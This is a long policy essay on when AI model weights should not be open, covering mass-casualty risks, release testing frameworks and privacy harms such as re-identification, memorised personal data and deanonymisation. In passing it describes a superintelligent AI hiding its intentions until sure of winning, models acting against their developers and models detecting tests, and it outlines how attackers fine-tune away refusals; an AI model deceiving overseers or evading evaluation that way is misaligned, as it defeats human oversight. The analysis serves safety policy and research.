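Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is far more worried. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at about 8 or 9%. He also said he took seriously the fear that AI would create a totalitarian world government. He wants a policy that does not avoid one of these disasters by bringing about the other.

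In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), which means building technology that makes defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other because easy defence lets people remain free. Where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody strong offers protection and stays in charge.

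He illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. By then cities monitor their wastewater and spot most new viruses early. When one gets through, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it within a day or so. Filters already remove much of the virus from indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This brings transmission below one new infection per case, so an outbreak that might have been five times worse than Covid dies out. These defences work without keeping knowledge from the attacker, and they work equally well against a natural virus.

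Buterin distrusts central control partly because central authorities can themselves cause disasters. He points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

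The problem with Buterin's plan is that installing air filters in buildings all over the world takes much longer than distributing a model's weights, which can be done in an afternoon. He acknowledges a version of this problem. The criticism of his earlier work that he found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready.

He proposes two stopgaps. The first is liability, mainly for users, since they decide what an AI does. Owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in causing a catastrophe would also be liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and each approval would have to cover every chip,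 so no country could exempt itself. He admits that both ideas have flaws, and that in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

In October 2026, Buterin supported Moonshot's decision to leave top-level offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its next model, Kimi 3.1, iProUP reports. In a joint British and American government evaluation, Kimi K3 had already scored 32.2% on a test of such skills, against an average of 76.2% for leading closed American models. Buterin argued that limiting what people can use a model for is much less bad than limiting who can use it. He feared the alternative was a society with identity checks for every interaction, where people's access to AI would depend on their credentials and nationality.

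*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, November 2026) criticises a plan, defended by Alexander, under which safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause just before reaching superintelligence and make their AI safe before releasing it. Buterin argues that if several laboratories tried this, each might see the others as the danger, and an arms race would follow. His alternative combines public weights with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He says he has only "medium confidence" in any of this.

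Buterin accepts the concern behind the mass-casualty exception and welcomes developers applying a similar limit to what a model learns, but he objects to reserving the weights for approved people. Although his October remarks were about hacking, the same reasoning would support leaving the most dangerous parts of virology out of an open model.

### Waiting for the first harm

Alexander made his own argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2026. He worries about AI takeover and doubts that open weights can last, but he would not campaign against them because he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them. In his view, pressing for action in advance makes enemies and uses up political influence, which he would save for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

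In his view, AI takeover qualifies because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. He thinks hacking doesn't qualify because, if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, everyone would panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are the hard case for opponents of restrictions. One response is that most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin also do not scale up to mass killing. On this view, AI would make an attacker twice as effective before it made one a thousand times more effective. Anthrax letters that would have killed one person would kill two, and the government would then ban everything.

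A mass-casualty exception is about the rare attack at the far end of the range, so the median should not reassure us. A record full of failures does not rule out one success that kills millions. The argument's stronger claim is that small disasters will come before large ones.

Alexander identifies the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose that attempts happen independently, on average once every two years, and that AI takes one year to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase. The chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI also makes attempts four times as common, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. These inputs are invented, but Alexander's reply does depend on attempts becoming more common.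 He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and he thinks that even if it doesn't make them more frequent, hacking alone will alarm governments enough.

His plan also works only if the ban comes in time. A ban after the first deaths would not recall the model that helped cause them. That may be tolerable if the model only doubled the killer's effectiveness, but the ban would be useless if a far more dangerous model were already on thousands of hard drives.

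Alexander's position is the least hostile of the three to the exception. He accepts it and expects governments to apply it to model weights eventually, but he doesn't want to spend effort pushing them to do so now. He thinks the possible benefits of open models are reason enough to give their defenders a chance to prove him wrong.

An early test of his prediction about hacking came in October 2026, with a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. It was a warning, but the flaws were a problem of AI and software in general, so a government that wanted to react had no obvious reason to start with open models.

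## The case for testing before open release

A developer can measure a model's abilities before anyone outside the company has the weights. Some people who value openness but accept the mass-casualty exception would base the release decision on those measurements. They would restrict a model if tests showed that it would substantially help someone carry out an attack, but not merely because its weights are open or it knows a lot of biology.

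### From monitoring to mandatory tests

The US government moved towards this view in 2024. In its report on open weights, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them but did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

This advice depends on someone knowing when to act. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, government bodies recognise limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them. They also have less time to decide than they used to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI now puts the lag at four months,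 the same figure Mozilla reported.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a firmer rule in his July 2026 statement opposing protectionist bans. One of his two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights hardly matter to this threat because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His remedies are to keep advanced chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation.

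Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will act against their developers' intentions. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that open weights may be riskier, but he wants to settle the question by testing rather than deciding in advance.

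The industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also supports evaluation, so the dispute is partly about timing. The signatories expect a broad community of outside researchers to find flaws in open models and build safeguards. Amodei thinks wide access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using ordinary materials, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. Outside researchers may well find dangers that a company missed, but if they find them after release, nobody can take the weights back.

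Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so it would gain from any rule that delayed its open competitors, but its own models would have to pass the same tests.

### Degrees of release

A test result can lead to partial release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would let a developer open a model only as far as the developer had shown it to be safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download it through a verified-access programme, much as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Özcan and colleagues add that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, in which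 case most of the world would have to do without them.

Verified access to weights is fragile because a single leak has the same effect as an open release. Sandboxes avoid this problem but rule out some research that needs direct access to the weights.

Özcan and colleagues mainly object that each company now sets its own risk threshold. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a closed model, Claude Opus 4, as a potentially high CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) risk. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks did not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the two companies had no common test to check this. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

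### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework works

The framework Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 is the most detailed attempt to turn this idea into a procedure for open weights. Tse and colleagues start from two kinds of limit. A red line marks an outcome nobody should accept, such as a model giving decisive help with a biological attack. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stricter safety measures.

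Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to grow with the size of the model. Once the model is trained, testers try to bring out the worst it can do by fine-tuning it as an attacker might, altering its weights directly and giving auditors full access to its internal workings. They then compare the results with existing models and tools to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add.

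Reviewers consider these findings along four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and under what controls people will use the model. Threat sources are whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, from malicious users to accidents. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Together, these three determine how much danger a release creates. The fourth dimension, societal resilience, is how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

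Reviewers can judge a hosted model roughly as customers will use it, but they have to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training. One skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for download by people who could never have done that work themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore set the trigger for open-weight models at a lower level of capability than for closed ones.

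The last step is to put the model in one of three zones. In the green zone the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone it restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model while it continues to evaluate the weights. In the red zone it suspends the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, only hosting sites, cloud companies and society's other defences can respond.

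### One model's path through the framework

In this invented example, a company has trained a large model called Heron. On a test of troubleshooting in a biology laboratory, human experts average 60%. Heron refuses most of the questions and scores 10%. After the company's own testers fine-tune it as an attacker would, it scores 58%. The best open model already available scores 40% after the same fine-tuning.

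| Dimension | Finding for Heron |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone could run it without filters or monitoring |
| Threat sources | Too large for most people's computers, but a professional team could strip its safeguards and host it for others |
| Enabling capability | 58%, because refusals would not survive an attacker's fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | Some countries screen DNA orders, while others do not |

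The reviewers put Heron in the yellow zone because it is close to expert level and well ahead of other open models. The company withholds the weights. It lets vetted biosecurity researchers study Heron, then offers it through a filtered and monitored service. If the company had planned only a hosted service from the start, the same 58% result might not have crossed any threshold. Tse and colleagues would have the company repeat the affected tests if it later gives Heron new tools or changes its training.

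Heron would add little if another open model already scored 57%. Comparing a new model with existing open models is reasonable for a single release, but it can mislead over several. Five releases that each add three points would raise the best open model's score from 40% to 55%, and none of them would look like a big step. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

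They also decide how much testing a model needs by comparing its capabilities with those of the leading closed models. Models ahead of them get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well behind get a lighter check. This saves effort, but relative capability is a poor measure of danger. If the leading closed models could help someone start a pandemic, an open model four months behind might be able to as well, without their filters.

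Societal resilience is even harder to apply. The same model can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how well prepared a society is, but an open model is available to every society at once, and a pandemic that starts in the least prepared country will spread to others. Tse and colleagues also don't give a formula for combining the four dimensions. They ask for an overall judgment, so two careful reviewers could put Heron in different zones.

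### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Most leading Western developers already have policies of this general kind. If a model's measured abilities cross a threshold, the company must add particular safeguards or limit access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Meta's current framework defines its thresholds by the disasters it wants to prevent. It lists three for chemical and biological weapons:

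- People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta then describes how each disaster could happen and tests how much a model would contribute before any safeguards are added. It rates a model "moderate or lower" if the model could not substantially contribute to any of these scenarios, and may deploy it without special safeguards against them. It rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It rates a model "critical" if the model would uniquely enable a scenario that no safeguard could prevent, or could contribute to one even during development.

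Meta may still deploy a "high" model if safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level. A hosted service can have filters and account checks, but few of these protections remain after an open release, so a "high" rating should usually mean the weights stay closed. Meta's first framework required the company to stop developing a "critical" model, as TechRadar reported. The current one allows development to continue if Meta judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

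Meta says its standards cover both open and closed deployments, but a rating for one kind of deployment does not apply to another. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model as moderate or lower risk "when deployed within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta's framework requires an updated report if moving from closed to open release materially changes the earlier assessment.

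None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese. The best-developed Chinese thresholds come from Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, rather than from the companies that publish the most popular models. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models against red and yellow lines in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. In July 2026, the lab and Concordia issued a second version of the underlying framework, with separate red lines for biological risks, chemical risks, cyberattack, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia adopts these lines for open weights, though as recommendations rather than binding commitments. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the researchers behind the tiered proposal, describes DeepSeek and Alibaba,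 two other Chinese developers, as releasing similar models without comparable evaluations.

Neither Meta's list nor the Chinese one has a separate entry for radiological or nuclear weapons, although people often speak of CBRN thresholds. This may be because the materials for these weapons are hard to get. The Chinese list is broader than the mass-casualty exception because it includes large-scale persuasion, which need not kill anyone.

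### How rarely developers run these tests

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, examines how developers evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most existing tests suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights, and it proposes four standards for open weights (PE1 to PE4). Only one of the 37 model families reviewed met all four, and most met none.

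Published attack simulations are especially rare. Stephen Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, and his co-authors wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it as an attacker would before release. That model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, remained below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold after the fine-tuning, according to the company. Other developers may have run similar tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check those results.

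Refusals are easier to measure than a model's underlying ability, but they can distract from it. The safety organisation SaferAI tested Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals is a fault, since refusals at least stop casual misuse. But even if it had refused every task, someone with the weights could have trained the refusals away, so its underlying ability would still have been the bigger concern.

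Z.AI was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### The cost to small developers

A university laboratory cannot afford months of attack simulations and outside audits, so supporters of testing would exempt most developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require frontier AI developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks. Tse and colleagues similarly limit their framework to models at or near the frontier in dangerous subjects.

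These limits don't affect most small developers, but someone has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and a developer's size is only a rough guide. A start-up could use distillation or a more efficient training method to build a dangerous model on a small budget. Giving models a cheap test for dangerous abilities first, then running expensive tests only on those that score high, would catch more of these models.

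Small developers who adapt an existing open model may need to do less testing. If the original developer has already tested what a well-resourced attacker could modify the model to do, those tests should cover most ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning on legal documents. A team that trains the model on new data about viruses would still need to test it again.

Even large companies can reasonably object to tests that reveal little. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) address this problem under the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They propose a three-step check on whether an evaluation is worth its burden. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the proposal, lists computing power, development effort and disruption to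 deployment among the burdens in its summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*.

### Improvements after the test

A more serious problem is that people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. Casper and his co-authors point out that fine-tuning on a few examples, or having a model reason through a problem repeatedly, can raise its performance well above what default tests show. The provider of a closed model can test each improvement and add safeguards, but an improvement to an open model may be discovered by an outsider, and nobody has to tell the original developer.

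A reassuring test result is weak evidence of safety, even if no one later improves the model. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that in the same month, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their test behaviour a poorer guide to how they will behave elsewhere.

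Tests of a single model can also miss its effects on other models. Attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even if tests correctly show that an open model has no dangerous knowledge, releasing it could make another developer's dangerous model easier to attack.

Supporters of testing can answer part of this with a safety margin. If attackers usually get somewhat more out of a model than its testers did, the developer can set the trigger lower. The right size for the margin depends partly on values. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, they could release hardly any capable model, but if they only had to look for danger and not find it, some dangerous models would be released. It seems right to demand stronger reassurance about pandemics than about fraud.

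### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the idea of a "DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is a state office where Americans get their driving licences, and it is known for long queues and indifferent clerks.

Delay is a real drawback of testing before release. A three-month wait for approval would keep a useful model from hospitals and small firms, and a model may be among the best available for only a few months. The delay would hurt open developers more if closed models got approval faster, though Amodei's proposal would apply to both kinds of model.

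Officials could also use their discretion to reward friends or punish critics. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, supports government oversight. But he describes the current American review as voluntary "in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls or other intervention (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

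Published pass marks and a fixed deadline would remove much of the room for delay and favouritism. But they would be hard to combine with Tse and colleagues' method, because a holistic judgment about four dimensions does not produce a pass mark. A narrow test for a few severe dangers would be easier to run fairly than a general inspection of everything a model might do, but it would miss dangers nobody had thought to test for.

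### Testing in every country

A model released openly in one country is available in every other, so a single laboratory outside the testing system can release a dangerous model that the laboratories inside it would have withheld. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's participation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

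MacCarthy is more optimistic about what one country can do alone. The United States could ban models that fail their tests, and hosting sites and cloud companies within its reach would have to comply. Dangerous models would then circulate underground, where ordinary businesses would not want to use them. He compares this to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns. But a ban that deters ordinary businesses would do little to prevent a mass killing, since a determined attacker needs only one copy and may be willing to look for it.

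MacCarthy also sees a role for bargaining with China. The United States and China already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and they planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. He argues that the United States gives away leverage by leaving open models out of its own review, when it could make safety testing a condition of access to the American market.

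A testing system could still delay the release of a dangerous model even if some countries didn't join. If laboratories in the system withheld such a model and the best laboratory outside it were six months behind, the delay would be about six months. Governments could use that time to extend DNA screening and prepare vaccines.

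## What counts as private: personal data, inferences and likenesses

People argue less about the privacy exception than the mass-casualty exception, because hardly anyone who favours openness thinks strangers' medical records should be open. They disagree about the privacy exception's scope, for example whether a record is still private once someone has removed the name, and whether the exception covers software that can identify who wrote an anonymous post.

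### Records without names

In the 1990s most American states collected hospital records, and many shared or sold copies that omitted names and addresses but often kept each patient's postcode, sex and date of birth. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave the same three details next to each voter's name, so anyone with both files could match them and link names to diagnoses. Working out whom supposedly anonymous data describe is called re-identification. Sweeney used it in 1997 to find the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, according to Hayes (2014), a columnist for *American Scientist*.

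Postcode, birth date and sex are together enough to single out most people. Suppose a postcode has 10,000 residents, spread evenly over 80 years of birth dates and two sexes. That gives 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three details probably singled out 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million).

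The close match is partly luck, because real populations are uneven and people in crowded places are harder to single out. In a postcode of 30,000 people, the same calculation gives only about 60%. Using the 2000 census, Golle found in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* that 63% of Americans were unique.

A unique record also does not identify anyone until somebody matches it to a second file that includes the name. Voter lists omit the many people who never register. Hayes reports a later test by Sweeney and two colleagues on 579 profiles from a project whose volunteers publish their own genomes. They matched 130 profiles to a single voter each, and at least 121 of the names were right. That is about a fifth of the profiles, far fewer than 87%, but still a lot if the volunteers expected to be anonymous.

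Publishers can reduce the risk by making the details less precise. Sweeney found that replacing the postcode with the town cut the share of people whose details were unique to 53%, and using the county instead cut it to 18%. But this makes the data less useful to a researcher studying whether people near a particular factory get ill.

### One person in a pool of DNA

Averages over large groups can expose individuals, though they seem much safer than individual records. Geneticists who study a disease often publish how common each genetic variant is among their patients, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell from such frequencies whether a particular person's DNA was included.

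The method requires the person's genetic readings and the variant frequencies in a comparable reference population. At each position, the analyst checks whether the person's reading is closer to the frequency in the pool or in the reference population. A single position provides almost no evidence, because one member barely shifts the average. But if the person is in the pool, these tiny shifts tend to go in the same direction, and over enough positions they add up to a clear signal. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

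Someone who already had a person's genetic readings could therefore learn that the person had been among the patients in a study, and so had the disease. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* records that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to such data because of this result. Researchers then had to apply for figures that anyone could previously download, which is a form of managed access. (Some data holders go further and let researchers work only inside secure research environments.)

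In 2018 the NIH partly reversed this decision, reopening access to the summary figures from most studies but keeping the controls for studies it considered sensitive. The method still worked, but an attacker needed a lot of information about the target to learn one more fact, and the restrictions had slowed research. A privacy exception can therefore narrow when an attack turns out to be less practical than it first seemed.

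### What models memorise

Most of what a language model learns from its training text is general, but it can also memorise particular passages, meaning that it stores them closely enough to reproduce them. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some of which contained people's names and contact details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found that more training data can be extracted from larger models, and that repeated text is easier to extract.

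In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models for memorized personally identifiable information (PII). They collected passages from old web pages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. They then gave each model about 150 words of the original text and counted how often it continued with the exact detail.

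| Model | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) | Twitter handles (of 9,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.2 3B | 329 (7%) | 388 (13%) | 548 (6%) |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B | 328 (7%) | 285 (10%) | 591 (7%) |
| EleutherAI's GPT-J 6B | 726 (15%) | 495 (17%) | 1,020 (11%) |

GPT-J's developers trained it on these pages, which probably explains why it did worst. Meta and Alibaba have not confirmed what training data they used.

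*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) argues that such figures exaggerate the danger because the prompt often gives the answer away. For example, anyone who knows a person's name and employer can guess an email address like first.last@company.com. Luo and colleagues tested models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. When little of it did, the models recovered almost nothing. Many of the phone numbers they did recover came right after a nearly identical number in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

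This is a good objection, and Nazare and colleagues did not screen out such hints. But guessing does not easily explain why the models recovered only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles when the team reworded the preceding text in English. Rewording may have removed some hints, but the drop also suggests that the models had stored some of the exact wording. The two teams also tested different models, so each could be right about the models it tested.

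The practical danger looks modest because someone who has the exact words that came before a phone number can usually find the number on the same page, unless the owner has since deleted it. Models also invent many details. When Nazare and colleagues translated the email prompts into French, Llama 3.2 3B produced an address 2,370 times and was right 195 times, and an attacker would not know which addresses were correct.

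### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous therefore avoids most of the law's duties when distributing or running it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

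Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from it, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The likelihood of obtaining that data must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, not just on average. Some models fail this test automatically, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that voice.

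The test is harder for open-weight models to pass. The EDPB notes that regulators may reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that unknown people can attack in unknown ways. A filter on a model's answers may make it harder to obtain personal data by asking, but it does not protect against someone who has the weights. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. An open model that is anonymous when released may stop being anonymous when somebody invents a better attack, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

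It is hard to say whether the models in the table would pass. Hundreds of recovered email addresses do not look insignificant, but a regulator might decide that few people are likely to extract an address they could find more easily elsewhere.

European law has since moved towards a more relative idea of personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that is able to identify the people and not for a recipient that isn't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR and making it easier to train AI on personal data. The EDPB opposed the change to the definition. A relative definition would probably help open developers less than closed ones, because a developer who gives the weights to everybody gives them to the people best able to identify someone. (A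 licence can forbid users to extract personal data, but the developer may never find out if they do.)

### Correction and erasure

The GDPR also gives people the right to have false information about them corrected and, in some circumstances, their data erased. A company that runs a closed model can block a false claim about someone within hours and leave the person's data out of the next version, which then replaces the old one for every user. The developer of an open model cannot do this for copies people have already downloaded.

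Removing a fact from a finished model is difficult even for a developer who keeps control of it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the weights so that a model no longer reproduces a particular fact. But Nazare and colleagues cite research in which facts that developers had removed in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. Deleting the original web page does not change models already trained on it.

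Developers of open models have to protect privacy mostly before training. They can avoid sources full of personal details, remove contact information automatically and delete repeated copies of the same page, but these steps don't catch everything in trillions of fragments of text. A method called differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, but it is expensive and makes the model less capable.

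### Naming anonymous authors

A model can also reveal things that were never in its training data. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could tell who wrote a single piece of text, without web access or a list of possible authors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers and had to recognise the reviewers from their other writing.

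Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users and correctly identified the reviewer for 78% of reviews from Nature journals. When its stated confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time, so a user can tell fairly well which answers to take seriously.

The method works only on people whose writing the model has already learned. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) had reported the same pattern in April. An earlier Claude model recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word snippets but could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names. A whistleblower who has never written in public is therefore much safer from this method than an academic or a popular blogger.

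People who have written little under their own names can still be identified from what they write anonymously. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that searches the web for someone who fits the facts in an anonymous profile, such as a profession, a city and an unusual hobby. They tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. Before the test, they removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 226 users (67%) correctly and named the wrong person for 25. It cost between $1 and $4 per person.

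Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages make little effort to stay anonymous. They also tried the agent on Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, from which identifying details had been removed. It appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would cost far more than $4 and couldn't work through a whole forum.

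Open-weight models can do some of this too. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors. It ranked the real author first 42% of the time, while twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. The human score is strangely low, since random guessing would give 20%, so chance is the fairer baseline for the model.

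But the high scores for naming an author without a list of candidates came from closed models. Desai and colleagues also found that closed models consistently beat open-weight ones at the related task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text and came up with its ideas. A ban on open weights would therefore leave the strongest known tools for unmasking writers available. Closed models rarely refuse to name an author, so their developers could make them refuse more often. Refusals would not stop someone using the method of Lermen and colleagues, which breaks the job into tasks such as summarising and searching that look harmless one at a time.

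### Faces

Face recognition poses the same problem with photographs. The American company Clearview AI copied billions of pictures from websites and built a search engine that takes a photo of a person and finds other pictures of them, usually with links to where they appeared. It sells the service mainly to police forces. Many of the pictures were already public, but most of the people in them had no reason to expect that a stranger could photograph them on the street and learn their names.

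Managed access is poorly suited to face recognition. Giving dangerous biological knowledge only to vetted specialists makes sense if the main fear is that a murderer will get hold of it. With face recognition, many people are at least as afraid of the police and the government, which are the most likely to be approved users. Making the tool available to everyone would spread this power more evenly, but it would also help stalkers.

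Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers the database and how it is collected, but not the underlying software. That seems sensible, because the same software can unlock a phone or sort family photographs, and it cannot name a stranger without a large collection of labelled faces.

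### Sexual images of real people

Some software makes fake sexual images of real people. Most people regard these images as a violation because they use someone's face and apparent body for a purpose that the person never agreed to. A narrow definition of privacy as control over true information would exclude them, since the scenes never happened and the images reveal no facts about anyone.

Open-weight image models have made these pictures much easier to produce. Users can download a small add-on file that makes a general image model reproduce a particular person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 such add-ons and similar model variants on public sites, 96% of which depicted women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Making an add-on can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home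 computer.

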